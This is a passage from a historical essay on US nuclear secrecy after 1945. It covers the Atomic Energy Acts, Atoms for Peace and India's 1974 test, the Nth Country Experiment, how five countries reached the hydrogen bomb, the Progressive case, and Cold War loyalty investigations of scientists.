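While the committee was working, Congress debated who should control atomic energy. The May–Johnson bill of October 1945, which War Department lawyers had drafted, proposed a part-time commission and allowed military officers to hold its top administrative posts. It set prison terms of up to ten years for security breaches. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected because they feared military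 control and wanted to exchange research freely again.

Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill, and in December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with a full-time civilian commission and looser rules on information. Groves opposed it, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak. In February 1946, news broke of the Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told McMahon's committee that Nunn May had passed on information about the project. Congress then kept the civilian commission the scientists wanted, but retitled the section "Dissemination of Information" as "Control of Information" and replaced the looser rules with strict ones on Restricted Data.

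The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* prohibited exchanging information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Those safeguards required an agreement with the Soviet Union, which rejected the American plan for international control. The ban applied even to Britain and Canada, which had contributed scientists to the Manhattan Project and had wartime agreements with the United States to share its results. Roosevelt had not shown these agreements to the Senate. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the act, told Winston Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if the senators had seen the 1943 agreement.

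A British cabinet committee decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb independently. Britain tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957. Full cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Congress had amended the law. By then Britain had spent more than a decade repeating work the United States had already done. The American cut-off was one reason Britain built its own bomb, but ministers also feared that the United States would return to isolationism and that Britain would lose its status as a great power, so they might have built one anyway.

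The ban could also be defended on security grounds. Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy, held an important post in the British atomic programme until his arrest in 1950, so any secrets the Americans had shared with Britain after the war might have reached Moscow. Quist reports that his exposure sharply reduced the limited exchanges the three wartime partners had been trying to revive.

### Atoms for Peace

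By 1953 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and would soon be able to offer other countries help with reactors. American officials worried that Moscow would win a propaganda victory while American law still prohibited similar offers. On 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed at the United Nations that the nuclear powers give some of their bomb material to an international agency for peaceful use. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace*, he also hoped to draw Moscow into talks on arms control. Meanwhile, he expanded the American arsenal from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000 during his presidency.

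The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed American companies to export nuclear technology if the recipient country promised not to use it for weapons. Starting in April 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission declassified most of the information that companies needed to build civilian reactors. A new security clearance with a simpler background check gave them access to some of what remained secret. The United States also trained foreign scientists at a new school at the Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, and agreed to cooperate with more than two dozen countries.

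In 1955 the United States sponsored a United Nations conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy, where it released many of its newly declassified reports. Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats the conference as an instrument of American foreign policy as well as a scientific meeting. The government and its scientists both wanted to win "hearts and minds" abroad by showing the benign uses of atomic energy.

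In August 1957 the United States and Britain announced that they would declassify all their research on controlled fusion, which aims to produce power by joining light atomic nuclei. They approved a joint declassification guide in January 1958, and the Soviet Union opened parts of its own fusion work that year.

According to Quist, the Energy Department later stated that the government had declassified all basic atomic science by 1953 and all information on civilian nuclear power by 1959. Companies could now design and build reactors without relying on secret reports, and scientists abroad could work on the same problems. The economic return was slower, and American officials in the mid-1950s did not expect their reactors to produce competitively priced electricity for at least a decade, although Strauss, by then the Commission's chairman, publicly predicted power "too cheap to meter".

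Some of the released information was also useful for weapons. By January 1960, nearly all the technology for isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified. Quist points out that a country could use this technology to obtain plutonium for bombs as well as for reactor fuel. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reports that the United States also shipped more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to 30 countries under programmes associated with Atoms for Peace.

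### India's 1974 test

India is the clearest case of a country using civilian assistance to make a nuclear explosive. In 1955 Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. The Arms Control Association dates the sale of 10 tons of heavy water to February 1955, but Schneider's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a State Department cable written after the test, puts the agreement in 1956. According to the Nuclear Museum, the reactor started in July 1960 and produced most of the plutonium for the device India exploded on 18 May 1974.

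The controls on the CIRUS reactor consisted mainly of promises. Abraham and Ramana quote India's promise to Canada to use the reactor and its products for "peaceful purposes only". India called its test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", partly because of that promise. In 1970, the United States had told India that it would not consider the use of CIRUS plutonium in such explosives peaceful. By then the reactor had been running for ten years.

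American officials had known about the risk from the start. In 1946 a State Department report had concluded that developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes and developing it for bombs were largely interchangeable. In September 1955 the physicist Isidor Rabi, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's advisory committee, warned that without effective international controls "even a country like India" would make weapons once it had plutonium. The US government went ahead to keep India from moving closer to the Soviet Union.

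The United States then paid little attention to India's nuclear program. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) includes a January 1972 warning from State Department analysts that India could probably hide preparations for a test. That August, an intelligence estimate put the chance that India had decided to test at "roughly even". Intelligence reporting on the program then declined for 20 months, and India's nuclear test surprised Washington.

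The CIRUS reactor and its heavy water contributed directly to the test. The contribution of the declassified science is harder to judge. Total American aid between 1954 and 1974, $93 million, is a poor measure of how much the United States contributed to the test, because three-quarters of it went to a power station at Tarapur rather than to CIRUS. The American government refused some requests, including one for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions.

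Continued American secrecy might not have stopped India either. Sarkar found in *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion* that India and France agreed to cooperate on reactor technology in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech, partly because both opposed American censorship of nuclear information. Canada could also have supplied a reactor without the United States, though it would have needed another source of heavy water. American help probably let India build a bomb sooner and for less money, but there is no good estimate of how many years it saved.

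Defenders of Atoms for Peace point out that it also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspections of civilian nuclear plants and eventually the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Arms Control Association credits these with detecting and stopping the diversion of civilian technology to weapons in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. But it also says that Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear programmes before the United States encouraged their interest, so inspections there contained a risk that Atoms for Peace had helped create.

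## Can a weapon design stay secret once outsiders can work it out?

By the 1960s, so much nuclear physics was available in good libraries that American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next small nation to build a bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the government, decided to test how much protection secrecy still gave.

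### The Nth Country Experiment

In May 1964 the laboratory asked a few physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design a fission bomb using only unclassified literature. Their instructions, which Frank (1967) reproduces in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, called for a bomb with a "militarily significant yield" and required that a few such bombs give a small country real influence over its foreign relations.

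David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work half-time, and Robert Selden, an Army officer, joined them full-time in March 1965. All three had earned their doctorates in 1964, in fields far from bomb design. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden could not remember hearing of implosion before.

The laboratory kept the three away from its weapon designers. The three sent every technical question in writing to a committee, which supplied calculations and the results of imaginary experiments, using only techniques from the open literature. The committee volunteered nothing. Dobson, Selden and Frank (1969), in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment*, compare the committee to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is driving the other way.

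The physicists chose implosion over the simpler gun design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. They had a complete early design by December 1965 and thought they could finish in "a month or two", but it took another year. By December 1966 the project had used three person-years, almost half of them on the final report and other paperwork. The following April the laboratory tested the device hypothetically and baked the team a cake that read "Welcome to the Club".

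The government has officially said that the experiment succeeded, but it has withheld the yield. Two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design ran calculations with computer codes that the three-person team did not have. They got different figures and concluded that the team's confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. A real country would probably have wanted a test explosion before relying on the bomb.

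Working inside a weapons laboratory may have helped the team. They kept a list of possible leaks. In one, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had gone out before being declassified, and the team could tell from her hurry that the subject mattered to the laboratory. But working part-time and having to put every question in writing slowed them down. They believed they could have finished a gun design much sooner, and the reviewers pointed out that a real government would care more about speed than about an interesting problem.

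The experiment tested whether the physicists could design a bomb, not whether a small country could make the material or build the device. Frank said such a country faced two major technical problems, first producing the material and second designing the bomb. Under the rules, the physicists had to assume that someone could make any material in any shape. They also worked only on a fission bomb, and they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing.

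Although the team used only public sources, almost every detail of their work was legally Secret Restricted Data. The laboratory had expected this and given them clearances at the start so they could lawfully keep their own notes.

### How five countries reached the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, which can release far more energy. The physicist Edward Teller had worked on one design, the "Super", since 1942, but calculations in 1950 showed that it would not work. In early 1951 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress a separate fusion stage, and Teller suggested using the fission bomb's radiation to compress it. Four countries besides the United States later built two-stage bombs.

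| Country | First fission test | First two-stage hydrogen bomb test | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

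By 1952, American scientists were arguing about whether Klaus Fuchs, the wartime spy at Los Alamos, had given Moscow the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had attended a secret conference in April 1946 on the Super, an early hydrogen bomb design. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote that the 1946 plans were wrong on every important point, so Soviet scientists following them would have failed too. He thought the American breakthrough had come from a series of accidents that a rival was unlikely to repeat. Edward Teller replied that the new design was a fairly small step from ideas of 1946, and that Fuchs himself had worked on using radiation for compression. According to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017), politics sharpened the dispute. If Teller was right, the Soviet Union might be ahead, and Oppenheimer and others who had opposed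 a crash programme were partly to blame.

Soviet sources now show that each man was partly right. De Geer (2018) reports in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, confirmed in 1996 that Fuchs had passed on the idea of radiation compression in March 1948. But Yakov Zeldovich, the Soviet project's leading theorist, read the report and did not see the idea's importance. Soviet security rules kept the report from most of his colleagues, probably including Andrei Sakharov, who might have understood it.

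Fuchs's report changed Soviet priorities more than it changed Soviet physics. Its detail persuaded Soviet leaders that the United States was working hard on a hydrogen bomb, and in 1948 they set up a second group of theorists, which Sakharov joined. Within months he invented a different weapon, the Sloika or "layer cake", which the Soviet Union tested in August 1953. It was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, but its designers struggled to make it much more powerful. Meanwhile Zeldovich's group spent years on the Soviet version of the Super, which failed, as Bethe had predicted.

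By January 1954, Sakharov and Zeldovich were planning to compress a Sloika with a fission bomb, and that spring Soviet physicists realised that radiation could do the compressing. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* compares three explanations for this insight: Zeldovich remembered Fuchs's report, a later spy supplied a hint, or Sakharov worked it out himself. The evidence for all three is circumstantial. Wellerstein and Geist found nothing in the declassified files to suggest that Soviet scientists knew how the American bomb worked. Even after building their own, those scientists were unsure whether the American design used the same principle. This makes a well-informed spy unlikely, though it does not rule out a brief hint.

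Another theory is that the United States gave the idea away by testing its bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, argued that fallout from the 1952 test contained unusual heavy elements, from which a skilled laboratory could infer that the fusion fuel had been under extreme compression. Vannevar Bush, the government's chief wartime science adviser, had urged the State Department to postpone the test, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to learn from it. But Sakharov had already suggested compressing the Sloika with a fission bomb in January 1949, almost four years before the test. In early 1954 he still lacked the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, and he might not have learned that from the fallout.

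The fallout theory has better support in Britain's case. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that British scientists told him in 1960 that they got the idea from debris from the 1955 Soviet test. American officials had given them the samples. Bethe was recalling a conversation from almost thirty years earlier, but he had been central to American work on fallout. He had no explanation for China's speed. France received no American samples and collected debris only on the ground, which Bethe thought less effective.

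The Soviet Union has the best-documented claim to have found the two-stage design independently, although Fuchs helped its programme early on. Soviet work may also have influenced the American design. Arnold Kramish, who had worked on intelligence for the Atomic Energy Commission, told De Geer that, shortly before the American breakthrough, he had told Ulam about Soviet experiments in compressing fusion fuel. Kramish believed this had prompted Ulam's idea.

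### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 Howard Morland, an anti-nuclear activist with little scientific training, set out to learn the principle of the hydrogen bomb and publish it. He wanted to make nuclear weapons seem less mysterious to his lecture audiences and hoped to challenge the Atomic Energy Act in court. He compared drawings in two encyclopedias, interviewed retired weapon scientists and, with $500 from *The Progressive*, a small left-wing magazine, toured six of the seven factories that made bomb components (Morland, 2005).

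Morland drew on conversations as well as published material. A student from Oak Ridge, where one of the factories stood, told him that radiation set off the fusion stage. At Los Alamos, a Manhattan Project veteran looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned something missing from it, and Morland then worked out the rest. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had challenged his graduate students for years to discover the secret, and none had. When Rathjens saw Morland's drawings, he sent them to Washington.

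In February 1979 the magazine asked the Energy Department, which had taken over nuclear weapons work from the Atomic Energy Commission, to check the article for accuracy. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication. American courts very rarely block publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

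The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee. The government argued that a writer could turn public facts into a secret by selecting and combining them, if the result threatened immediate and irreparable harm. Morland's success did not mean everyone already had the information. In a sworn statement supporting the government, Bethe said the article contained design concepts he could not find in the public literature.

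The magazine's experts disagreed with the government. One affidavit, printed in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, said that the basic secret filled only eleven lines of the manuscript and that many competent scientists could work it out from public documents. Ray Kidder, a Livermore weapon designer, became the main witness for publication, according to Morland's introduction to *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told MPR (1979), a radio broadcaster, that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to research the subject in public libraries. The court order barred Knoll from saying whether anyone else's published account was correct.

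In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) blocked the article in March with a preliminary injunction, a temporary order until a full hearing. He accepted that finding and combining scattered facts took skill, citing as an example the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that would not work and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because a hydrogen bomb also required a large, advanced industry and a team of talented scientists.

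Warren then reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those documents were historical and because the Atomic Energy Act specifically allowed injunctions. He found the act neither too vague nor too broad to apply to a magazine.

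Warren gave great weight to the worst outcome but did not estimate how likely the article was to cause it. His own findings suggest that the likelihood was low, since few countries without a hydrogen bomb had the industry to make one. He took the fact that only five countries had built one in 26 years as evidence that the information was hard to find, but it is equally consistent with the factories being hard to build. He also decided the matter on written statements, without hearing the experts cross-examined.

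The Federation of American Scientists had urged a settlement, partly because it expected similar disputes over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered to appoint five mediators, but the parties did not agree to this.

Over the next six months the secret became harder to contain. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a Livermore report on hydrogen bomb tests on an open shelf in the Los Alamos library. The government said someone had declassified it by mistake, and Warren kept the injunction in place. In August Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote an open letter to a senator with his own explanation of how the bomb worked. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed it on 16 September. The government then dropped its case as pointless. Morland says the letter contained obvious errors and gave officials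 an excuse to withdraw.

The lawsuit itself put more information at risk. The government's attempt to suppress Morland's article signalled that he was broadly right. When the government dropped the case, it told the court that some of its own secret filings were more sensitive than the article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time. Morland also used what he learned during the case to correct several mistakes. The article appeared in November 1979, and he published the corrections a month later.

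The government withdrew, so the appeals court never decided whether the born-secret doctrine could lawfully stop private citizens from publishing ideas they had worked out themselves. The doctrine stayed in the statute. Warren's ruling supports the government's reading of it, but it was a preliminary decision by a trial judge and does not bind other courts.

### Ideas, test data and materials

By 1979 secrecy had kept the principle of the hydrogen bomb from the American public for 28 years, but from the Soviet Union for only about three. The basic design of a fission bomb was even less secure, since three newly qualified physicists at Livermore could work it out part-time. Secrecy better protected test results and the computer codes that weapon designers checked against them. The Livermore team had neither, so it could not predict its bomb's yield with confidence. A country without such data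 could still build a bomb, but it would have to run its own tests or accept a less reliable weapon.

The main obstacle for most countries was making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The Soviet Union had stolen drawings but still had to find uranium and build reactors, and India got its plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. By 1960 the United States had declassified most plutonium technology, so the main barriers were the cost of the plants, the skill needed to run them and foreign controls on equipment. Some countries with the necessary industry, such as Japan and West Germany, chose not to build a bomb.

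This better explains why so few countries have nuclear weapons than how quickly those countries advanced. France tested a fission bomb more than four years before China did, yet China tested a hydrogen bomb 14 months before France. A shortage of material may have contributed to the French delay, but not knowing the right design could still delay a country by years, even if it already had a working weapons industry, as France did.

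## What did loyalty investigations do to scientists and to security?

Restrictions on documents did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing on secrets, because the British government had vouched for him and his work gave him access to them. After the war the United States put much more effort into vetting people. Investigators checked the beliefs, friends and habits of millions of employees, including scientists at government laboratories and defence contractors.

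### How the boards reached a decision

Truman started the first comprehensive loyalty programme on 21 March 1947. *Executive Order 9835* (Truman Library) required a loyalty investigation of everyone entering civilian government employment and a check of existing staff against Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) records. Each agency appointed loyalty boards, each made up of at least three of its own officials. An accused employee could receive written charges, have a hearing and bring a lawyer, and could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a central Loyalty Review Board for an advisory recommendation.

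The boards could count against an employee membership of any organisation that the Attorney General listed as subversive, or "sympathetic association" with it. Investigators could withhold the names of confidential informants if they told the agency enough to assess the informants. According to *The Federal Loyalty Program* (Rackow, 1961), board members often did not know who had made the original complaint. An employee could hardly show that an accuser was mistaken or held a grudge if nobody at the hearing knew who the accuser was.

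The standard of proof changed twice in six years. At first, a board needed "reasonable grounds" to believe that an employee was disloyal. Truman's *Executive Order 10241* (1951) required only a "reasonable doubt" about the employee's loyalty. Eisenhower's *Executive Order 10450* (1953) allowed an agency to keep an employee only if doing so was "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security". Each change made it harder for employees to clear themselves and riskier for officials to clear them. The State Department cleared the diplomat John Service four times between 1945 and 1949, then dismissed him after the Loyalty Review Board re-examined his case and found a reasonable doubt about his loyalty.

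Eisenhower's order also covered heavy drinking, mental illness, homosexuality (which it called "sexual perversion") and anything that might expose a person to blackmail. It abolished the Loyalty Review Board, so appeals ended inside the employee's agency. In 1956 the Supreme Court limited the order's summary procedures to sensitive jobs, but the ruling did not help scientists who worked on secret weapons.

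The Atomic Energy Commission had its own procedure, which covered about 80,000 people. A security officer could settle minor doubts in an informal interview. Otherwise the Commission sent the person a statement of charges, and a local board of three held a hearing and advised the local manager. The manager then sent a recommendation to the general manager in Washington. If it was unfavourable, the person could take the case to a review board before the general manager made the final decision. The accused could not question anyone the FBI treated as a confidential informant.

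In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled for an engineer named Greene who had lost his Defense Department clearance. The Court found that neither Congress nor the president had authorised the department to deny people the chance to confront their accusers. The Atomic Energy Commission then gave its employees and applicants this right, with few exceptions. It was the first government agency to do so, according to Wulf's *An Administrative History of Personnel Security Programs in the Atomic Energy Commission* (1976).

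### How many people lost their jobs?

Under Truman's programme, investigators referred 26,236 cases to loyalty boards between 1947 and 1953. Wulf reports that in 560 of these cases, about 2 percent, the government dismissed or refused to hire the person on loyalty grounds. Another 6,828 cases ended because the person withdrew, and the Army dealt with 569 under separate laws. The boards had cleared the rest or had not decided them when the programme closed.

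The programme's effect is hard to measure because many people resigned while under investigation. *Loyalty Boards in U.S* (1951), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, gave 308 dismissals by April 1951 and 3,103 resignations during investigations. Some of those who resigned may have expected to lose their cases, while others may have wanted to avoid a long suspension or may have found a better job.

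The figures for Eisenhower's programme are worse. In October 1954 the Civil Service Commission announced that 6,926 security risks had left the government in 13 months, including people who had resigned. Only 1,743 of them had "subversive" information in their files, yet leading Republicans talked as if security risks and subversives were the same. The State Department reported 590 security cases of its own, 11 of them subversive, while the Commission counted 117, 43 of them subversive. The Air Force's chief security officer was willing to bet that up to 95 percent of his service's cases were ordinary dismissals for unsuitability. Rackow suspected that the figures were deliberately padded. Today in Civil Liberties History's *Civil Service Reports on Impact of Federal Loyalty Program* gives a later total of 8,008 security risks, 5,912 of them unrelated to loyalty.

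None of these totals counts scientists separately. The best evidence about individuals comes from case studies, such as the roughly 300 that the lawyer Adam Yarmolinsky and his colleagues collected in the mid-1950s. Time's *An Orwellian Glimpse* notes that they had to work without the government's files. They relied on written charges, replies and hearing transcripts, so they could see what the government alleged but not always why it believed the allegations.

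### Edward Condon and the Fort Monmouth engineers

The physicist Edward Condon directed the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory. In March 1948 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Un-American Activities called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security", mainly because of his contacts with Soviet-bloc diplomats and his interest in scientific exchange with the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had just cleared him, and the Atomic Energy Commission cleared him that July. President Truman refused to give Congress the loyalty files.

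Condon became director of research at Corning Glass Works in 1951, but he needed a clearance for its military work. A security board granted one in July 1954, but the Navy suspended it in October. Condon gave up his application rather than face another review, and left the job. Nobody had shown that he disclosed a secret, and he had been cleared repeatedly, but this did not protect him because none of the clearances was final.

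The Army Signal Corps had about 1,300 scientists and engineers developing radar and other electronics at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey (Zahl, 1952, *Physics in the Signal Corps*). The Army had reason to worry about security because Julius Rosenberg had worked for the Signal Corps during World War II. In 1953 the fort's commander secretly told Senator Joseph McCarthy's subcommittee that he suspected communist subversion. McCarthy's hearings made the suspicions national news.

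The Army suspended 42 employees at Fort Monmouth, mostly engineers. Monmouth Timeline's *Tail Gunner Joe Sets His Sights on Fort Monmouth* reports that the Army eventually reinstated 40 and the other two resigned. The grounds included attending a benefit rally for Russian children. According to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *McCarthy's Conduct of Fort Monmouth Hearings Hit in Bar Report*, 38 of the 42 were Jewish, though the Army rejected a charge of anti-Jewish bias.

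Time's *Toward a McCarthaginian Peace* reported that the Signal Corps had suspended 33 people independently of McCarthy's investigation, although he often gets the blame for all the suspensions. Army Secretary Robert Stevens said that the Army had been "unable to find anything relating to espionage". McCarthy's side pointed to Signal Corps documents in Soviet hands. A general testified that the United States had shipped much of the laboratory's equipment to the Soviet Union as wartime aid, and InfoAge, a museum on the site, says this explains how the Soviets got the documents.

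By spring 1954, 24 employees besides those suspended had lost their clearances but kept their jobs. John Phelps, a Yale instructor who studied the cases, called these employees a "leper colony" in The Harvard Crimson's *Yale Man Claims Monmouth Case Handled Unfairly*. He warned that such treatment could seriously hamper defence research, but he did not measure the effect.

An earlier case at a nearby Air Force laboratory shows the trouble with unseen informants. Moment's *They Had The Wrong Name At The Wrong Place* (2011) describes how the Air Force suspended Milton Rosenberg, an engineer unrelated to Julius Rosenberg, in September 1950 for associating with a suspected communist. The accusation came from a neighbour who had supposedly seen the two men through a window. At the hearing, the neighbour appeared in person and said he could not confirm it. The Air Force reinstated Rosenberg with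 back pay after six months, but the FBI investigated the same charges again in 1953 and 1954.

### J. Robert Oppenheimer

On 23 December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Of its 24 charges, 23 concerned his ties to communists, most of them from before and during the war. The other was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and slowed work on it. A friend, Haakon Chevalier, had once mentioned to him a way to send information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused, but he delayed reporting the approach and then lied to security officers about it in 1943, inventing details. The Commission had known most of the facts about his associations when it cleared him in 1947, before the standard became stricter.

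A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The only scientist on the board dissented. The Commission agreed by four votes to one on 29 June, the day before his contract as an adviser expired. The majority cited defects of character and his continuing friendships with communists.

Henry Smyth, who wrote the Smyth report and was the only scientist on the Commission, dissented. He argued that a clearance decision was meant to predict whether someone would endanger secrets. Oppenheimer had known the most important secrets for more than a decade, much of it under surveillance, and nothing in the record indicated that he had ever revealed any. Smyth thought the remaining incidents, including the lie about Chevalier, did not outweigh that history.

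The majority of the Atomic Energy Commission wrote that it had given no weight to Oppenheimer's opinions on the hydrogen bomb, but the hearing board's majority had found his conduct on that programme disturbing enough to doubt whether he should be employed again. Wulf treats the case as a dispute over military policy fought through a security hearing. The lie and the friendships were real, but the government had tolerated them while it wanted his advice.

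The hearing was also unfair, whatever anyone's motives were. The board read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI listened to his conversations with those lawyers. In December 2022 Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says the process was flawed and violated the Commission's own regulations. Her order corrected the procedure and did not rule again on whether Oppenheimer had been a security risk.

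### Passports and visas

The State Department also refused passports to American scientists it suspected of communist sympathies. In 1952 it stopped the chemist Linus Pauling from attending a London meeting on the structure of proteins. Some writers have suggested that he would otherwise have discovered the structure of DNA, because he might have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs. This is conjecture, since Pauling received a passport that summer and visited England without seeking them out. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports because of a person's beliefs or associations.

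Visa refusals and delays kept some foreign scientists away from conferences in the United States. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked at Los Alamos, could not get a visa for a nuclear physics conference in Chicago in 1951. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had also worked on the wartime bomb project, applied to attend and received neither a visa nor a refusal. The French mathematicians Laurent Schwartz and Jacques Hadamard had trouble getting visas for the 1950 mathematics congress in Massachusetts but were eventually able to attend. Schwartz was there to receive a Fields Medal, the leading prize in mathematics.

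These refusals seem to have protected few secrets, if any, because Peierls and Oliphant already knew a great deal about the bomb and the conferences were open. The harm fell mostly on American scientists, who lost the chance to question their foreign colleagues.

### Did the programmes stop spies?

Defenders of the programmes could point out that Soviet agents had worked at Los Alamos and in the Signal Corps. The historian David Oshinsky, who wrote a biography of McCarthy, told Moment that Fort Monmouth had no real security during the war and that people's loyalty was assumed. Several of the known spies were committed communists, so it was reasonable to ask about politics. An agency that waited for proof of espionage before withdrawing a clearance would usually act too late.

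They also argued that access to secrets was a privilege. In 1950 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of Dorothy Bailey, a government employee who had never learned who accused her. It reasoned that the president could remove anyone whose loyalty he doubted, because nobody had a right to a government job. The Supreme Court divided equally, which left the ruling in place. But the appeals court also struck down a three-year ban on employing Bailey elsewhere in the government, which it considered a punishment. This distinction between dismissal and punishment did little to protect a weapons physicist, because every suitable employer might require a clearance.

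Supporters of hiding informants' names argued that informants would otherwise stop talking. In 1953 a federal judge accepted this argument when merchant seamen challenged a similar programme for ports, but an appeals court disagreed two years later. The Atomic Energy Commission kept its clearance programme after it allowed people to confront their accusers, which suggests that critics were right that a clearance programme was compatible with that right.

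The loyalty programmes caught very few spies. Seth Richardson, chairman of the Loyalty Review Board, told a Senate committee in 1950 that the investigations had not uncovered a single case of espionage. A defector and the Venona decrypts exposed Nunn May, Fuchs and Rosenberg. The decrypts also led the FBI to Judith Coplon, a Justice Department employee arrested in 1949, two years after Truman's programme began.

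Some questioning did expose security breaches. Joseph Petersen, a codebreaker at the National Security Agency, had passed secrets to the Netherlands, an American ally. *Hunt for Reds in U.S. Employ*, a press article, describes how FBI agents questioned him, and how he called them the next morning and handed over a cipher document.

The main purpose of loyalty investigations was to keep spies away from secrets, so whether they caught spies is an incomplete test. The Signal Corps dismissed Joel Barr in 1942 and Rosenberg in 1945 for communist ties, without knowing that they belonged to a spy ring. These dismissals are the best evidence that political checks could remove dangerous people. But Barr soon found secret radar work at a private company, Western Electric. Truman's order partly addressed this weakness by creating a central index of everyone government agencies had investigated. Barr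 and another member of the ring, Alfred Sarant, had fled abroad by the time McCarthy held his hearings, and Moment reports that McCarthy never learned of the evidence against them.

Nobody has measured how many potential spies the programmes deterred. Soviet intelligence had recruited many of its wartime agents through the American Communist Party, so excluding party members probably made recruitment harder. But it had already suspended much of its American work in late 1945, after defectors exposed its networks. Later spies could also avoid political suspicion. Two National Security Agency codebreakers, William Martin and Bernon Mitchell, held clearances when they defected to Moscow in 1960.

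### What the country lost, and the case of Qian Xuesen

The best-documented losses were to individuals, who went months without pay, had their reputations damaged or lost their jobs. The government also lost advice from Oppenheimer and Condon, though no one can say which decisions that advice would have improved. Some scientists emigrated. Princeton did not renew the physicist David Bohm's appointment after he refused to answer a congressional committee's questions, and he moved to Brazil in 1951. Others continued defence work elsewhere. Sidney Rosenberg, another engineer whom the Air Force had suspended and cleared, left the government in 1957 and worked on guidance for reconnaissance satellites at Lockheed.

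Qian Xuesen is the most famous scientist the United States lost to loyalty investigations. He came from China in 1935, became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped the American military study German missiles in 1945. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The government revoked his clearance in June 1950 because the FBI believed he had joined the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China that summer, customs officers seized his papers, and immigration officials detained him for about two weeks. Prosecutors never charged him with spying.

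Immigration officials then ruled that Qian should be deported as a former communist, but other officials kept him in the country until his knowledge of secret work was out of date. He left in September 1955, while the United States and China were negotiating over citizens each had detained. The following year he became head of China's new missile research academy.

Five years was long enough for many technical secrets to lose value, but Qian still knew how to train engineers and organise a large research programme. Dan Kimball, the Navy official who had tried hardest to keep him in the United States, later called his treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

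It is much harder to say how many years Qian saved China. China's first missile, launched in November 1960, was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and the Soviet Union had supplied missiles, drawings and advisers. Qian's leadership probably mattered more after Soviet help ended that year. China flew a longer-range missile of its own in 1964 and tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966. But other Chinese engineers had also trained abroad, and there is no comparable programme without Qian to measure his contribution against.

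He might have left even if the government had not revoked his clearance. He had applied for citizenship, and he decided to leave within weeks of losing the clearance, which suggests that the investigation drove him out. But he had family in China, and other Chinese scientists returned there after 1949 without first losing a clearance.

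## Why did the government try to restrict cryptography research, and what came of it?

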